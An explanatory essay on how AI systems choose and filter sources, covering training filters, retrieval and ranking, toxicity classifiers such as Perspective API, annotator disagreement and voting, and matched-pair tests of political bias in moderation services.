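# Who decides what counts as biased when AI systems choose sources

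## How AI systems choose sources, and where judgments of bias enter

Source curation is the choice of which documents an AI system learns from, retrieves, ranks high or cites. In chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, it happens at two stages. Developers first train the underlying language model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Later, when a user asks about something recent, the chatbot searches for documents and reads them before it answers, a step engineers call retrieval. Far more text exists than either stage can use, so both exclude most of it.

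Much of the sorting relies on labels that mark a page as toxic, an outlet (a whole publisher or website) as unreliable, or a magazine as left-leaning. Each label reflects somebody's judgment, and critics on the political left and right dispute many of those judgments.

### The path of one article

In a hypothetical case, a regional newspaper publishes a long report on abuse in a county jail and quotes the guards' insults word for word. The article can drop out at any of five stages on its way to a chatbot's answer: the training filter, the search index, retrieval, ranking, and the model's choice of what to cite.

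Before anyone else chooses sources, a news publisher can post a file on its website named robots.txt, which lists the crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) it wants to keep out. Compliance is voluntary, but anyone can read the file. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the files of reputable news sites with those of misinformation sites. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. If developers obey these files and do not buy licences instead, accurate journalism is left out of training data more often than misinformation is, even before anyone has labelled a source.

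Suppose the newspaper lets the crawlers in. The developer, or whoever assembled the developer's dataset, then runs a training filter over the pages. One common tool is a blocklist, which excludes documents that contain certain words or come from certain websites. Another is a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how likely people are to judge a text abusive, hateful or rude. Either could remove the jail report because of the insults it quotes. Some dataset builders publish their filtering code, which a specialist can read. Makers of commercial models mostly describe their filters in general terms, and an ordinary user can't find out whether a given article got through.

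The chatbot may still find the report by searching if the report is in a search index, the stored catalogue of pages that a search engine consults instead of the live web. The search company decides which pages to include in the index. A user can search for the exact headline to see whether the report appears, but if it doesn't, the user will not learn why.

The next step is retrieval, in which the chatbot turns the user's question into one or more queries and the search system returns matching pages. The companies that run the chatbot and the search system design this step between them. The results depend a good deal on the wording of the queries, which the user often does not see. A query about "jail conditions" can miss an article that uses the words "detention" and "beatings".

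The operator ranks the matches by a formula that it sets and largely keeps secret. The formula can include an outlet's standing, for example through a reliability rating, which scores how far the outlet meets stated standards of accuracy and openness. The ordinary results page gives users only a rough idea of which sources the AI system had available. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises an audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, which used 55,393 queries to study AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. Nearly 30% of the domains cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of results beside them. *User First Intelligence* also reports a comparison by Grossman and colleagues of Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries. On average, the sources that two systems shared made up less than 20% of all the sources the two used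 between them.

Last, the language model reads the retrieved sources and decides which to use and cite. It learns how to choose during training, not from a written rule, and the operator can only influence its choices through instructions. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models, most of them small, on 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that compares left, centre and right coverage of the same event. For each event, a model received one article from each side and had to pick one. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and the outlet's name strongly influenced the choice. Hiding the names changed the picks. When the researchers swapped names between articles, models still picked right-leaning stories labelled with the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling models not to favour any source had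 little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. Smaller models from the same companies showed much weaker preferences.

Khan and colleagues do not call the preference a fault, and they did not establish its cause. Swapping outlets' names changes both the political reputation and the reputation for accuracy attached to an article, so the experiment cannot show whether the models were responding to politics or perceived quality.

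Outside news, it is easier to say which item is better, and such preferences can override quality. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models, several of them recent, search the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They rotated each list of results so that every item appeared once in every position, then looked at pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When a model chose only one of the two, it chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time if that item came from a source it generally preferred and the better one came from a source it generally avoided. The figure was 2% when the sources were reversed and 19% when both were neutral. Hiding the source's name and address weakened the preference. Whether the figure would be close to 68% for news is a guess, because a question about jail abuse has no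 list of requirements to judge the results against.

The user sees the result of this last stage as a list of citations, which leaves out the articles that were not selected. The list is also an incomplete record of what the model read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points to work by Strauss and colleagues that distinguishes the pages a chatbot visited from those it cited, and cautions against treating citations as a full record of what was retrieved.

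### Three kinds of label, three meanings of "biased"

The labels used along this path measure different things. A toxicity or safety label concerns the harm a text might do, for example through abuse or dangerous instructions. It usually applies to a single document and often comes from a classifier trained on examples labeled by human annotators. A reliability label concerns accuracy and editorial practice, and usually applies to a whole outlet. NewsGuard, a company, sells such ratings. A slant label gives the political leaning of an outlet or text, which is separate from its accuracy. The jail report could have a high toxicity score, come from an outlet with an excellent reliability rating, and lean a little to the left.

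In practice, labels for accuracy and political leaning overlap. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took their labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates outlets on both. Their "reputable" group included "Left-Center" and "Right-Center" outlets whose factual reporting was rated high, but excluded outlets further to the left or right, however accurate they were. That may be a sensible way to build a clean comparison, but it makes political leaning a criterion for being "reputable", which a later user of the list could easily miss.

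People use the word "biased" for three different complaints about a source. They may mean that it is *inaccurate*, that its errors are *unequal*, with more mistakes about one group than about another, or that it is *slanted* towards one political side.

Suppose a newspaper campaigns for lower taxes and fills most of its front pages with stories about government waste. A fact-checker samples 200 of its articles, half about Democratic politicians and half about Republican ones, and finds two errors in each half. The newspaper is slanted, but it is accurate by any ordinary standard, and its errors are evenly split between the parties. If all four errors had been in the articles about Democrats, the overall error rate would still be 2%, but the errors would be unequal. A reliability rating based only on the overall error rate would miss that difference.

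All three complaints apply to the labelling systems as much as to the sources. A toxicity classifier can have a low error rate overall and still flag one group's acceptable speech more often than another's. (Machine learning has yet another use of the word. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, distinguishes discriminatory bias from "inductive bias", the assumptions without which no program could generalise from its examples to new cases.)

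### The value judgment inside a threshold

A toxicity classifier gives each text a score, and the system excludes, hides or downranks texts that score above a threshold. Wherever the threshold is set, the system can still flag acceptable texts (false positives) and miss texts it should have flagged (false negatives).

Let *p* be the probability that a page is harmful, *W* the cost of wrongly excluding an acceptable page, and *M* the cost of wrongly letting a harmful one through. Excluding the page is a mistake only if the page is acceptable, so the expected cost of excluding it is (1 − *p*)*W*. Keeping it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of keeping it is *pM*. Exclusion is the cheaper course when

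(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*).

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives the general form of this rule. Ling and Sheng's *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (2008) derives the simple version, in which correct decisions have zero cost.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If letting a harmful page through is four times as bad as removing an acceptable one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Suppose the jail report scores 0.3. It stays under the first threshold and is removed under the second, although its score is the same. If the scores are accurate, 70 of every 100 pages with that score are acceptable, so the lower threshold removes all 100 to stop 30 harmful ones. People would disagree about whether that trade is worthwhile. More data about the pages would make *p* more accurate, but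 it would not settle what *W* and *M* should be.

The stricter rule can be rational. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. But someone has to set the cost of each kind of mistake, and Ling and Sheng remark that researchers usually assume these costs are "given and known". Keeping the customary threshold of 0.5 is also a judgment about costs, because it treats both mistakes as equally bad.

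The choice involves more judgment than the formula suggests, partly because *p* is rarely a probability of harm as such. A toxicity score estimates how people would label the text, so *p* reflects the annotators' idea of what is harmful before anyone chooses a cost. Stewart (2021) makes a similar argument about misinformation in *Detecting Fake News*, that people make value judgments both when they decide what sort of content deserves a flag and when they label instances of it.

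The harms *W* and *M* also fall on different people. Dropping the jail report loses the newspaper some readers and may harm the prisoners much more, while keeping it exposes other people to the insults. *Risk Analysis in Automated Misinformation Detection* (2026) proposes weighting such risks by an item's impact on each group of stakeholders, which at least forces whoever sets the threshold to list those groups.

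### Rudner's argument and the objection to it

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argues that scientists make value judgments because their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. His examples are a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles that might be defective. We rightly demand more certainty about the drug, for ethical reasons. The same argument applies to filtering web pages, where the hypothesis is "this page is acceptable."

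Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to others. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gave the objection its best-known form. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician is deciding whether to inject a child with it, and a veterinarian whether to inject a monkey. The same evidence might justify injecting the monkey but not the child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe must therefore fail one of them, whereas a scientist who gives both the same probability lets each weigh it against their own stakes. Jeffrey also rejected Rudner's answer to the objection, arguing that scientists have no more business accepting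 hypotheses about probabilities than any others. He admitted that his own view faced difficulties, possibly fatal ones, but did not think they made Rudner's view tenable.

The dispute is still open. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but offers a new argument for his conclusion as it applies to scientists who advise governments. Karaca extends the conclusion to yes-or-no classifiers, arguing that modellers must decide how much weight to give each kind of error while they build the model, and that these weights reflect social values. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, finds some such arguments too hasty but agrees that value judgments enter once someone builds a working system.

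Jeffrey's division of labour is more workable in software than this might suggest. Elkan recommends something close to it, which is training the classifier on the data as they stand and considering how harmful each kind of error would be only when acting on its probabilities. A dataset builder could follow that advice by publishing every page with its score. The labels would still contain judgments, but someone else would choose the score a page needs to be kept.

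Someone would still have to make that judgment. Jeffrey claimed that the scientist could do without a view of what is at stake, but he never claimed this of the physician. Whoever runs a filter is in the physician's position, because they must either include a page in the training data or leave it out. Jeffrey compares this kind of choice to deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake, where a man cannot arrange to fall only part of the way in if the ice breaks. Ranking can move a page down the list by degrees, but the models that Song and colleagues tested received at most ten results per search, so they could not see anything ranked below tenth.

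Jeffrey's complaint about single verdicts applies especially to training filters, because they act long before any user asks anything. A company building a homework helper for ten-year-olds and one building a research tool for civil-rights lawyers would want different thresholds for the jail report. If both start from the same filtered dataset, the people who filtered it have already chosen one threshold for both.

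## Crowd workers who label text as toxic

A toxicity threshold is a cutoff on a score that a classifier produces. The classifier learns to score text from the judgments of people who are paid small amounts to read comments. For most of the past decade, the standard source of these scores has been Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) A newspaper or researcher sends Perspective some text and gets back a number between 0 and 1.

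Jigsaw will close its Perspective API after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It is offering users no help in moving to another service, and gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure. But Perspective's scores are already built into a lot of other work. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 29 of them, researchers used it to filter training data for language models, and in 61 they used it to evaluate such models. Detoxify, the most popular open-source alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released.

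### How Perspective makes a score

In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, reconstructed how Jigsaw turned this definition into labels. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower read comments, some from the pages where Wikipedia's editors argue about articles, and rated each on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". They saw each comment without the conversation around it. The instructions contained eight examples, and workers first took a test on comments whose "correct" answers Jigsaw had already decided. At least ten workers rated each comment, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label.

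The workers' instructions covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, *or* otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public definition requires both. Under the workers' looser instructions, a courteous defence of a widely disliked opinion could count as toxic, because some readers might leave. It is also doubtful that toxicity generally drives people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds.

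Jigsaw's later documentation, which the software tool ModsysML reproduces in its help pages, describes a simpler procedure. Between three and ten annotators say whether a comment is toxic, and the label is the share who say yes, so six out of ten gives 0.6. A neural network then learns to predict the label from the text. In the version that Rieder and Skop studied, the software first converted each word into a list of numbers that roughly captured its meaning, and the network learned which combinations tended to have high labels. The score for a new comment therefore estimates the share of annotators who would call it toxic. A comment that nearly everyone finds mildly rude can score higher than a veiled threat that half the annotators miss, because the score doesn't measure severity.

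According to the same documentation, a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in any real forum. If a score of 0.7 does mean a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset, and 5% of the comments on a newspaper's site are toxic, the chance that a comment scoring 0.7 on that site is toxic is only about 11%. Bayes' rule gives this figure by multiplying odds of 7 to 3 by odds of 5 to 95. Anyone who treated 0.7 as the probability of harm when setting a threshold would exclude far more acceptable text than they intended.

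A classifier can be bad even when its labels have been carefully checked. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that after Jigsaw audited its annotators' labels for accuracy, users still found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments containing identity terms, such as "I am a gay man." A second audit traced the problem to the choice of training comments. Most of the comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were abusive, so the model had learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw responded by listing 51 identity terms and adding Wikipedia articles containing them as non-toxic examples. This worked well for the listed terms but didn't settle how to decide which terms to list.

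People outside Jigsaw had few ways to contest any of this. Developers could submit corrected scores through the API, but the writer of a flagged comment had to appeal to the website that had used the score. Researchers could measure disparities but not explain them. If Perspective over-flags a dialect, the cause might be who the annotators were, what Jigsaw told them or which texts they saw, and Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw's documentation is not detailed enough to show which. Jigsaw also retrained the model with little notice. When researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test sentences, 49% fewer counted as toxic.

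### How far annotators agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items to which two annotators give the same label, but it flatters them when a label is rare. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same answers were assigned at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means annotators disagree more than expected by chance.

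Suppose two annotators read 100 comments. Each marks six as toxic, but they have only one of those in common. They disagree about ten comments, so they agree 90% of the time. But nearly all of their 200 answers are "not toxic", so answers paired at random would disagree only 11.3% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 10/11.3, or about 0.12. Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar the measure is named after, advised relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

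*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected toxicity ratings of posts about eight identity groups. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) had workers label posts about the 2024 US election. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) studied reclaimed slurs, insults that some members of the insulted group now use among themselves.

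| Study | What annotators judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Suvarna and colleagues | Toxicity of posts about a group | 0.30 (LGBTQ+) to 0.47 (women) |
| Wang and colleagues | Four labels on election posts | Satire 0.11, speculation 0.15, hate speech 0.18, sensationalism 0.21 |
| Chance and colleagues | Posts containing a slur | N-word 0.06, f-word 0.15, b-word 0.21 |

The satire label shows why the correction matters, because pairs of annotators gave the same answer 92% of the time. Wang and colleagues also report a much higher average alpha of 0.62, but only for the groups of annotators who agreed most on each label.

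### What a majority vote does to a minority

Whoever builds a dataset usually has to turn conflicting answers into one label, and the commonest way is a majority vote. Imagine a text that offends every member of a group and nobody else. The group makes up 20% of the annotator pool, and five annotators drawn at random vote on the text. At least three of them must belong to the group for the text to count as toxic. The probability is

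10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

or about 6%. If the group is half the pool, the probability is 50%.

Adding annotators makes the smaller group more likely to be outvoted. With eleven annotators instead of five, the chance that a majority flags the text falls from 6% to about 1%. Wang and colleagues defend majority voting partly by citing a theoretical result that errors shrink exponentially as more workers vote. That helps when annotators make independent mistakes about a question with a right answer, but when they disagree because they belong to different groups, extra votes make the smaller group's view less likely to affect the label. A rule that flagged the text if any one of the five objected would catch it 67% of the time, but it would also flag text that only the most easily offended annotator disliked.

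The same thing happens to political minorities. Only three of the 34 workers in Wang and colleagues' study were Republicans, and three workers judged each post. If workers were assigned at random, a post that offended every Republican in the pool and nobody else would have offended a majority of its judges less than 2% of the time.

Perspective keeps some record of the disagreement by labeling text with the share of annotators who object, so the text would get about 0.2 instead of "not toxic". A website that hides comments above 0.7 would still leave it up. The label also doesn't show whether everyone in one group objected or a fifth of every group did.

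Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, studied the judgments of 16,221 Americans who said which of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan should be removed. The respondents were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace. When judging the same comments, women asked for removal slightly more often than men (33% against 30%), and lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents slightly more often than others (33% against 31%). Black respondents (35%) and Asian respondents (39%) both asked for removal more often than white respondents.

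Chen and Lee then simulated pools of 20 moderators drawn from these respondents, varying who was in them. For each comment, one randomly chosen moderator's recorded answer decided whether it stayed. They measured how much toxicity, as rated by each group, fell after the removals. As the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women dropped from 22.5% to 12%. LGB users got a smaller reduction than other users until LGB moderators made up about 40% of the pool. When five moderators voted on each comment, that threshold rose to roughly 70%, and Black users remained worse off than white users until about 60% of the pool was Black. The voting results are less certain because most respondents had not rated the same comments, so Chen and Lee had to estimate the missing answers.

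Making the pool representative did not eliminate the gaps either. Chen and Lee built four pools to match real populations, including the US public and Reddit's moderators. In all four, Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%. The researchers do not present these figures as estimates for any actual platform. Their measure also leaves out acceptable comments that a stricter team removes by mistake. They controlled for party when comparing groups but did not vary it in the pools, so the simulations cannot show how conservatives or liberals would fare.

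### Errors in both directions

Two studies led by the computer scientist Maarten Sap strongly influenced research on who annotators are. In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on widely used academic datasets were more likely to flag tweets in African American English. In 2022, they asked annotators about their beliefs as well as their identities. More conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black text as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. On anti-Black text, Perspective's scores were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on the scale. That last result calls for caution because political scientists have long disputed whether such scales separate racial hostility from conservative opinions about policy.

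Wang and colleagues found what looks like the reverse. In their election data, annotators further to the right were slightly more likely to label text "hate speech" (a correlation of about 0.14) and slightly less likely to label it "speculation" (about −0.07). The study's definition of hate speech included false statements that damage a person's reputation, so in an election it could cover attacks on politicians as well as on minorities. The evidence is also thin. The statistical tests treat some 3,000 judgments as separate observations, but only six workers called themselves conservative or very conservative, so one or two unusual people could have produced the pattern.

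*ModelCitizens* shows a second kind of error. Suvarna and colleagues took 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups, among them Black people, Muslims and women, and used a language model to add conversations around many of them, for 6,822 posts in all. Three annotators from the group in question and three from outside it judged whether each post would be toxic *to that group*. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and the outsiders said "toxic" more often. They saw harm that members did not see in posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. With posts about Asians, however, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw.

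This is compatible with Chen and Lee's finding that Black respondents wanted more removed than white ones, because the two studies asked for different judgments. Chen and Lee's respondents judged ordinary comments by their own standards, while Suvarna and colleagues' outsiders guessed how members of a group would react to statements about that group. A classifier built on outsiders' labels could easily both miss abuse that a group would recognise and flag speech that the group finds harmless. In the earlier example, if a text offends all the outsiders and no member of the 20% group, a majority vote of five labellers marks it toxic about 94% of the time.

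Suvarna and colleagues treat the members' ratings as the correct answers. Existing systems such as OpenAI's moderation tool matched those ratings 63.6% of the time on average, and a model trained on the ratings beat OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5%. These results show that a model can learn to predict members' ratings. Because the researchers counted the ratings as correct from the start, the results cannot show whether a filter should follow them.

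### Is disagreement an error?

The traditional view is that annotators disagree because some have misread the text or the instructions, and that better training and clearer rules would fix this. Some disagreement clearly fits this view. When Wang and colleagues first recruited workers without strict entry requirements, some ticked every box or none. This stopped once the researchers accepted only experienced workers with high approval rates, and they expect that training would raise agreement further.

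In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) tested how much clear wording helps when people label political positions rather than toxicity. They showed sentences about parties to about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and another 2,000 in the United States, and asked whether each party was in favour, against, or taking no stance. Some sentences stated a position explicitly, such as one in which Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult. Others only hinted at one, such as a sentence in which Republicans say many immigrants are crossing the border. Some respondents saw the party's name, while others saw "X" in its place.

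Respondents across the political spectrum nearly always gave the expected answer on the explicit sentences, and their distance from the party made almost no difference. Ideology had small effects on how they judged the hints, which varied between the countries and with the definition of a correct answer. Hiding the party's name did not reliably weaken the influence of ideology, but in an exploratory analysis it made people about 15 percentage points less likely to misjudge a hint. So careful design can remove some disagreement, at least when the text contains an answer. Judging whether a comment is "rude" or "unreasonable" is more like judging the hints, because readers have to supply part of the answer themselves.

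Others argue that much of the remaining disagreement is useful information. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) examined apparent disagreements about Reddit comments in six languages and found that many reflected defensible readings of the same comment. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to report how much people agree and to document which groups differ. Jigsaw has accepted part of the criticism, acknowledging in the notes to one of its public competitions, *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, that majority voting "discards meaningful information". It instead showed people two comments and asked which was more toxic, because individuals may have different thresholds for calling a comment toxic. Comparing pairs helps with that problem, but not when groups would rank the comments in a different order.

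The strongest evidence against settling what counts as toxic by choosing the right annotators is a study of reclaimed slurs led by Christina Chance, who also co-wrote *ModelCitizens*. Chance and colleagues recruited 21 people from communities that have reclaimed the n-word, f-word or b-word, picked 100 posts for each slur, and asked whether each post should be reported as hate speech. Even among these annotators, agreement was low, with alphas between 0.06 and 0.21. On the reporting question, knowing that the author belonged to the community raised agreement only from 0.15 to 0.18. Except with the b-word, Perspective's scores matched the annotators' answers better when the annotators assumed the author was an outsider, which fits a model that is given no information about the author.

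The sample was small and came from networks of people who work in AI, and Chance and colleagues do not claim that it represents anyone else. They also chose not to train the annotators, so we don't know how much a detailed rulebook would have raised the alphas. It might well have raised them a lot, but then the agreement would show that people can follow the rulebook, and its author would have decided which uses of a slur are acceptable.

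High agreement can also arise because the annotators are alike, which van der Velden and colleagues call annotator sample bias. Language models, which increasingly do this work, are a likely example, since models trained on much the same text may agree with one another for that reason alone. In Wang and colleagues' study, labelling 1,000 posts cost between 5 cents and $9 per model, against about $130 for one human worker. The best combinations of models reached an average alpha of 0.70, but on hate speech the individual models' agreement with the human majority was only 0.28 to 0.46 on a related measure, Cohen's kappa.

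Röttger and colleagues argued in 2022 that whether to suppress disagreement depends partly on what the labels are for. A forum that enforces a written rule needs moderators to apply it the same way, while a researcher who wants to know whom a text offends needs the variation. Jigsaw's Perspective combined these purposes uneasily, since Jigsaw asked workers for their impressions and then gave forums and researchers the same score.

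### Models that keep the disagreement

The easiest way to preserve disagreement is to publish every annotator's answer alongside the combined label. A developer can then train a model to predict the full spread of answers and output, for example, a 20% chance that a reader will object. Predicting *which* readers will object also requires information about the annotators.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts how individual annotators would label a text. The model learns from their past answers, together with each annotator's identity and background. Whoever runs the system then specifies a jury, for instance twelve people of whom six are women and three are Black. The software finds annotators in the dataset who fit, predicts each one's answer to the new text, and combines the answers into a verdict. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up so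 that the result does not depend on one draw. In Gordon and colleagues' study, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the outcomes.

If the predictions are accurate, a jury with seven of its twelve seats reserved for one group will always find a text toxic when it offends only that group, and a jury with two such seats never will. The operator still has to choose how to allocate the seats, though the software makes that choice visible and easy to change. Allocating them in proportion to population would give a group that makes up 20% of the population two or three seats, and it would still be outvoted. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, make a case for letting annotators from the targeted group set the standard. Others would balance the jury by political party, which a later section discusses.

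The predictions can also be wrong. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for people who identified as LGBTQ+ and 0.78 times as high for people who regularly saw others attacked, but no single trait or experience determined how a person labeled a comment. If members of a community agree as little as Chance and colleagues' annotators did, a simulated juror chosen for belonging to it may be a poor guide to what another member would say.

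One alternative is to let each reader decide what counts as toxic. The same 2021 study found that tuning Perspective to individual users made it more accurate for them, and Jigsaw once offered a browser extension, Tune, that let readers set how much toxicity to see. This suits a comment section, where a comment hidden from one reader can stay visible to another, but it cannot work for training data, which a developer filters once for everyone who will use the model. Some newer classifiers, such as Llama Guard, instead take a written policy along with the text. Hartmann and colleagues observe that this lets whoever writes the policy define toxicity.

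Letting the targeted group decide also requires someone to choose which group that is. *ModelCitizens* includes a statement that women should not wear a hijab because it is a symbol of oppression. It lists Muslims as the targeted group, so Muslim annotators' labels are treated as correct. It could as easily have listed women, and a secular woman who left a religious family might judge the statement differently from a woman who wears a hijab by choice.

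## Testing toxicity classifiers for left-right differences

If a classifier can learn one group's idea of what is offensive, it might also learn one party's. Conservatives in the United States have long complained that automated filters treat their side more harshly. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, was an early attempt to test that complaint on a chatbot company's filter. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, examined only the hate scores from the moderation system that OpenAI ran alongside ChatGPT in January 2023.

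He combined 19 sentence templates with 356 unflattering adjectives to make 6,764 insults and applied every insult to each group, so the insults to liberals and conservatives differed only in the group's name. In all six of his left-right pairs, including Democrats and Republicans, the insults to the left scored higher on average. He got similar results with other templates and with adjective lists of 26 to 820 words.

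The gap was consistent but modest. The choice among eight ideological names explained 6.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice among four party names explained 2.4%. The adjectives and templates accounted for the rest. Scores also differed between names for the same side, and insults to "right-wing people" scored higher than insults to "leftists".

Rozado thought the filter mostly protected groups that the left regards as disadvantaged, such as women rather than men. He also pointed out that this explanation failed in some cases, since the filter gave little protection to old or poor people, and few would call Democrats a disadvantaged group. He did not establish what caused the political gap.

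His test varied who was insulted, whereas the conservative complaint is about whose posts get flagged. But if partisans mostly insult the other side, a filter that is stricter about insults to Democrats will flag more posts by Republicans.

### Whether the gap persists

Rozado's figures are for a system OpenAI no longer offers. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced a replacement based on GPT-4o, and the company shut off its older text-only moderation models in October 2025.

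OpenAI has also trained moderation models on sentences very similar to Rozado's. *Omni moderation information for developers* describes templates in which some subject is "selfish" or "foolish". In the training data, OpenAI labeled these sentences hateful if the subject was a demographic group and safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket. A model trained this way could do well on a template test without treating ordinary posts any more evenly. Its treatment of Democrats and Republicans might also depend on whether OpenAI put political parties on its list of groups.

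The largest later test includes OpenAI's newer filter. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes wrote 958,500 hateful sentences about 125 groups, 17 of them ideological, and ran them through seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, Jigsaw's Perspective, and four general-purpose models. The groups included Democrats and Republicans, but Fasching and Lelkes concentrated on differences between systems and did not discuss the gap between the parties. Their paper therefore doesn't settle whether Rozado's result holds for the newer filter.

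The choice of system seems to matter a great deal. The same insults to "woke people" averaged 0.417 on OpenAI's service and 0.943 on Mistral's. OpenAI's service gave insults to Christians an average of 0.814, nearly twice its score for "woke people", which a simple bias to the left would not easily explain. But most definitions of hate speech treat religion, unlike being "woke", as a protected characteristic, so comparing these two groups is a poor test of political bias.

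A model may also flag only one of two statements with similar scores. OpenAI's service seemed to flag anything above about 0.40, whoever the target was, while the general-purpose models behaved as if they had different thresholds for different groups. Mistral Large, for instance, flagged insults to Christians and "woke people" at around 0.4, but insults to Asians only at around 0.5.

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) provides some direct evidence about parties. It measured how much more often models wrongly flagged acceptable text when the text had a prefix naming a political topic.

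| Model | Rise in false positives, Democratic topic | Rise in false positives, Republican topic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.38 points | 1.16 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 points | 1.06 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00 points | 0.16 points |

The Republican topic hurt performance more in every model, but the effects are small, and the GPT-4 gap could be chance, judging by the published standard errors. All three models are also old. Still, like Rozado's result, this one suggests a disadvantage for Republicans. The filter he tested was less likely to flag insults about Republicans, while these models were more likely to flag harmless text that mentioned them.

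Critics on the left also object to false positives, because they say filters silence minorities who write about their own lives. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) set out to test whether moderation services would block stories because of the identities in them. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) swapped the names of minority and majority groups in otherwise identical sentences and found that commercial services mostly gave higher hate scores to the minority versions. The differences were larger in harmless text than in hateful text, and OpenAI's service seemed the least biased. A filter that reacts strongly to a group's name may therefore protect the group's members from insults while making it harder for them to talk about themselves.

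### What a matched pair can show

Researchers call tests like Rozado's "matched-pair tests" because the two texts in each pair differ only in the group or party they name. The researcher writes both texts to be equally toxic, so a difference in their scores can't be explained by one side's posts really being worse.

But the same wording can mean different things when applied to different groups. One of Fasching and Lelkes's phrases is that a group needs to go back to where it came from. This is a familiar threat against immigrants, but it hardly makes sense when applied to college students or Lutherans. Another phrase, that a group is taking our jobs, fits only some of the 125 groups. A classifier that scored all these sentences alike would be ignoring differences that most readers would notice.

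People who defend unequal scores argue that the same insult does more harm to a group that already faces violence or discrimination. Rozado thinks treating groups differently is a slippery slope and usually contrary to the values of liberal democracy. For race or religion, a matched-pair test can measure the gap in scores but can't show which view is right. The method is much better suited to the two big American parties. They are similar in size and take turns in power, so it is hard to see why "Democrats are dishonest" would be more harmful than "Republicans are dishonest".

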